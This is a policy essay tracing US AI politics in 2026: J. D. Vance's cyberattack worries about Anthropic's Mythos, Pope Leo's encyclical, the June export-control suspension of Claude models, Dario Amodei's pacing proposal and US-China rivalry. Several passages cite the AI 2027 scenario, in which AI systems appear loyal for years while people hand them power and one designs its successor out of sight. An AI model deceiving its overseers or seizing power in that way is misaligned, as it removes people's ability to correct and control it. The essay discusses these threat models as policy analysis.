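Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that people might "very soon" wake up in a world without cybersecurity. In April 2026, he discussed a version of that danger on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find flaws in software on their own. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on people familiar with the call, describes Vance as alarmed. He warned of cyberattacks on small-town banks,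 hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to handle, and told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC story about a call on the same subject a week before Mythos came out. The participants it lists include the heads of two security firms but not Elon Musk, whom the Journal names, so there may have been two calls.

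In 2025 Vance had speculated about bank accounts and satellites, but by the time of the call he had a real product in mind and could say who was likely to suffer first. The danger was still attacks on computer systems, and the Journal's account of the call contains nothing about AI that its makers can no longer correct.

In response, administration officials asked Anthropic, which was already keeping Mythos from the public, not to extend access to more of the companies and organizations that run critical digital infrastructure. They also considered an executive order that would create a formal oversight process for the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, compared the process to the approval of new drugs. David Sacks objected that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". Ramkumar and colleagues describe the response as a shift from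 the administration's earlier language about winning the race with China. Vance helped prompt the shift, although he had warned in Paris that regulation could kill the industry.

A White House briefing on the latest models had contributed to his alarm. Reading *AI 2027* a year earlier had not visibly changed what he said about policy, so a demonstrated ability to break into computers seems to have influenced him more than a forecast did.

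### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He presented it ten days later at the Vatican, where he thanked Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, for taking part.

Leo's central demand was that AI be "disarmed". In his address, which the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives in full, he explained that this means freeing AI from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He had heard troubling accounts of weapons that hardly anyone can govern, and of algorithms that use prejudiced data to deny people health care or work. He compared his demand to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament,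 which rests on the idea that any great technical power needs moral judgment and "public control".

Governments would therefore have to keep AI under public control and use it for the common good. Companies would have to treat decisions about technology as matters of conscience and make them together with the people their systems affect. Leo did not ask anyone to stop building AI. He told his listeners not to fear it, compared it to a construction site, and said the Church had no technical answers to offer.

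Leo's demand that no country use AI for domination still bears on Vance's argument for racing, because Vance feared that China would use AI to dominate Americans. If both governments accepted the demand, Vance would lose his main reason to race. But he could not know whether China had accepted it sincerely, and moral teaching offers no way to check. Nuclear arms control, the closest thing to Leo's own comparison, has relied on inspectors as well as conscience.

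At a White House briefing on 19 May, exactly a year after his audience with Leo, Vance said he was looking forward to reading the encyclical, according to The Dialog's *Magnifica Humanitas*. A week later he told NBC News that he had read only "bits and pieces", but that they sounded "very profound" (OSV News, 2026). *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) adds that he considered it a necessary act of moral leadership.

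By his own account, Vance got what he had prayed for. He had hoped for guidance on living with the changes AI would bring, and much of Leo's address is about that. But Leo also called for public control, which only governments can exercise, so part of the work went back to politicians such as Vance. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* was more critical of this division of labor, arguing that the Church had succeeded where American politicians had failed, in connecting the national debate about AI to the question of what it means to be human.

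The US government was also unprepared for AI's effects on workers, the subject that had led Leo to choose his name. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in The Atlantic's June profile, *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), that no country seemed to have "a thought-out plan" for those effects.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government had ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not an American national, and had not made the order public. Anthropic cut off all its customers from both models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, presumably because it could not tell which were American.

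The government first let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It then withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Most customers had gone without the models for 19 days.

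This answers one part of Douthat's question that Vance passed over in 2025. The government has legal power over AI companies and can use it quickly, since a single unpublished order took a leading company's products away from everyone. But it used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and give the government no obvious authority to stop an American company from training a new model for its own use.

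Halting a release also doesn't halt development. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their models while customers waited. The controls might have slowed them a little, because they also covered "deemed exports", which include giving a foreign national access inside the United States, and AI companies employ many foreigners. In *AI 2027*, though, the dangerous work happens inside the company. Agent-4 designs its successor in OpenBrain's data centers, and a ban on selling Agent-4 would not have prevented that.

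The June order also did not test Vance's worry about China. A pause in development would reduce the American lead, but taking a model off the market for three weeks has very little effect on it. If anything, the government was trying to protect that lead by keeping the models away from foreigners.

### Two answers to the problem of stopping alone

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed a way to slow development itself, in which the United States and China would open their AI research to each other. Each government could then see whether the other was racing, whereas Vance had pictured an American president who must decide without knowing what China will do.

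The proposal answers his objection directly, but he might not accept its main drawback. Openness about research lets a rival see how the work is done as well as how fast it is going, so the country that is ahead gives more away. The proposal is also hard to start, because both governments would have to admit inspectors before they had much reason to trust each other. In *AI 2027*, diplomats fail at this point.

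In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead proposed pacing, the industry's term for a deliberate slowdown that stops short of a halt. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate, so that work on the risks can keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since about the summer.

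Amodei, like Vance, thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and Bauschard (2026) agrees with him in *The Race to What?*. But Amodei wanted to make a slowdown possible by holding China back. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. If that worked, the American lead would grow, and companies could use some of it to work on safety. Mowshowitz had suggested the same thing in 2025, when he wrote that the United States could build a lead large enough to give some of it up.

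China's commerce ministry rejected the essay within two days, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The reaction shows how the two routes conflict. Cutting off China's chips makes it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but it gives China less reason to join a slowdown, because Chinese leaders can see any such offer as a way to keep them behind. Chinese experts saw it that way. They told Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that Americans for and against a slowdown were both trying to contain China.

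Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. Four days after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model it would delay because of the call.

### What Vance said about slowing down

Trump responded first, on 13 September, the day after the essay came out. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he called the concerns a "hoax", Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*.

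Reporters asked Vance about the calls for a pause on 14 September, and IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) gives his answer at length. He said that it was "something that we're concerned by" but that the government wanted to regulate smartly. He then said that China was engaged in a long-term race and that the United States had to "stay ahead of the curve". He also found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like a Trojan horse, without saying what he thought it concealed.

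Vance's words fit a narrower reading than the refusal Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He declined to endorse a pause, as he had in 2025, and for the same reason. But in 2025 he had called Douthat's question a good one and asked whether China would pause too. In September 2026 he treated the race as a settled fact and was suspicious of the people who wanted to slow it.

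He was harsher later that week. According to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he criticized developers who create dangerous systems and then demand that governments control them. In the headline of a Greek report, Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026), he tells companies to stop if they are building Frankenstein.

That is sound advice for a company with no rivals, but a company that stops while its rivals continue is in the position Vance feared for the United States. He thought this was a good reason for his country to hesitate to stop, so he might have accepted the same reason from Anthropic or OpenAI. A government can solve the problem for companies by binding all of them at once, as the companies were asking it to do.

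At the end of September, Vance spoke about loss of control, which he had avoided in 2025. Sina Finance's *万斯谈AI* (2026) reports him saying that AI would not seize nuclear weapons and slaughter people as in the *Terminator* films, and that companies must answer for the safety of their products. Douthat had set the *Terminator* scenario aside to ask about milder ones. *AI 2027* describes a different scenario, in which AI systems appear to serve their governments for years and people willingly hand them power, and Vance's point does not address this even if he is right that *Terminator* is fantasy.

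A few days later Vance compared the excitement about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to governments' response to Covid-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). If he meant that frightened officials overreach, the comparison fits poorly with his own fear in April.

His views on what AI does to people's inner lives changed less. He told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that there was some "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain uses of AI, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) notes his unease about treating AI as a person. He had already told Douthat in Rome that he worried about chatbots and lonely teenagers.

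### How much China's progress should count

Vance's case against a pause depends on how close China is and on what it could do with a lead. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, much as Chan had told Congress. Opponents of a slowdown stress how small that gap is. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, and Leavy (2026) made a similar case in the British magazine UnHerd, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A gap of some months still leaves room for a short American pause, though not a long one.

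Bauschard doubts the second half of the argument. He accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, minerals, alliances and skilled engineers matter too. Some people reply that AI will become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, but Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

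That is a serious problem for Vance's position in particular, because enslavement to Chinese AI would require technology this overwhelming. But Bauschard's questions show only that the danger is unproven. A government that waits for proof might get it too late, and Vance could fairly say that he would rather not take that risk.

A different objection, described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), is that Chinese advances are closely tied to the pace of progress in the United States, so stronger American regulation could slow both countries. One possible reason is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese companies couldn't copy new American models this way if American companies didn't release any.

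If this argument is right, a long pause would be less harmful than it looks, but the United States would still lose some of its lead during a short one. Suppose China is six months behind when the United States stops. Chinese companies could spend the next six months catching up with existing American models, so the lead would shrink, as Vance feared. After that they would have to find improvements themselves, which is slower than copying. The argument would fail if Chinese laboratories no longer needed American models to learn from.

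### Beijing, the Accord and the end of the year

Vance had asked whether China would pause, and in 2026 his government had chances to ask China's leaders. Ramkumar and colleagues reported that the two governments considered opening official talks about the risks of AI before Trump's May summit with Xi Jinping in China. AI was again likely to come up at the two leaders' planned meeting in Washington in late September, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), though each country saw the other as the problem.

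Trump's public statements that month made a joint slowdown seem unlikely. On 21 September he wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat. At the United Nations he then dismissed international control over AI as a "globalist scheme", according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. Even an agreement limited to the United States and China would need inspections and limits that bind both countries.

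At home he preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just systems far beyond human ability, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Amodei went further in November, when the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlined a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would give the government the authority over development that it lacked in June, and would slow the loop that drives the plot of *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies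 were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same possibility on 2 December. Regulatory capture is also one plausible meaning of Vance's Trojan horse.

The next day the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Auditors alone do not slow AI development, but the United States could not show China that it had paused unless someone outside the companies could check. It would need much the same access to Chinese laboratories to answer the question Vance had asked in Rome.
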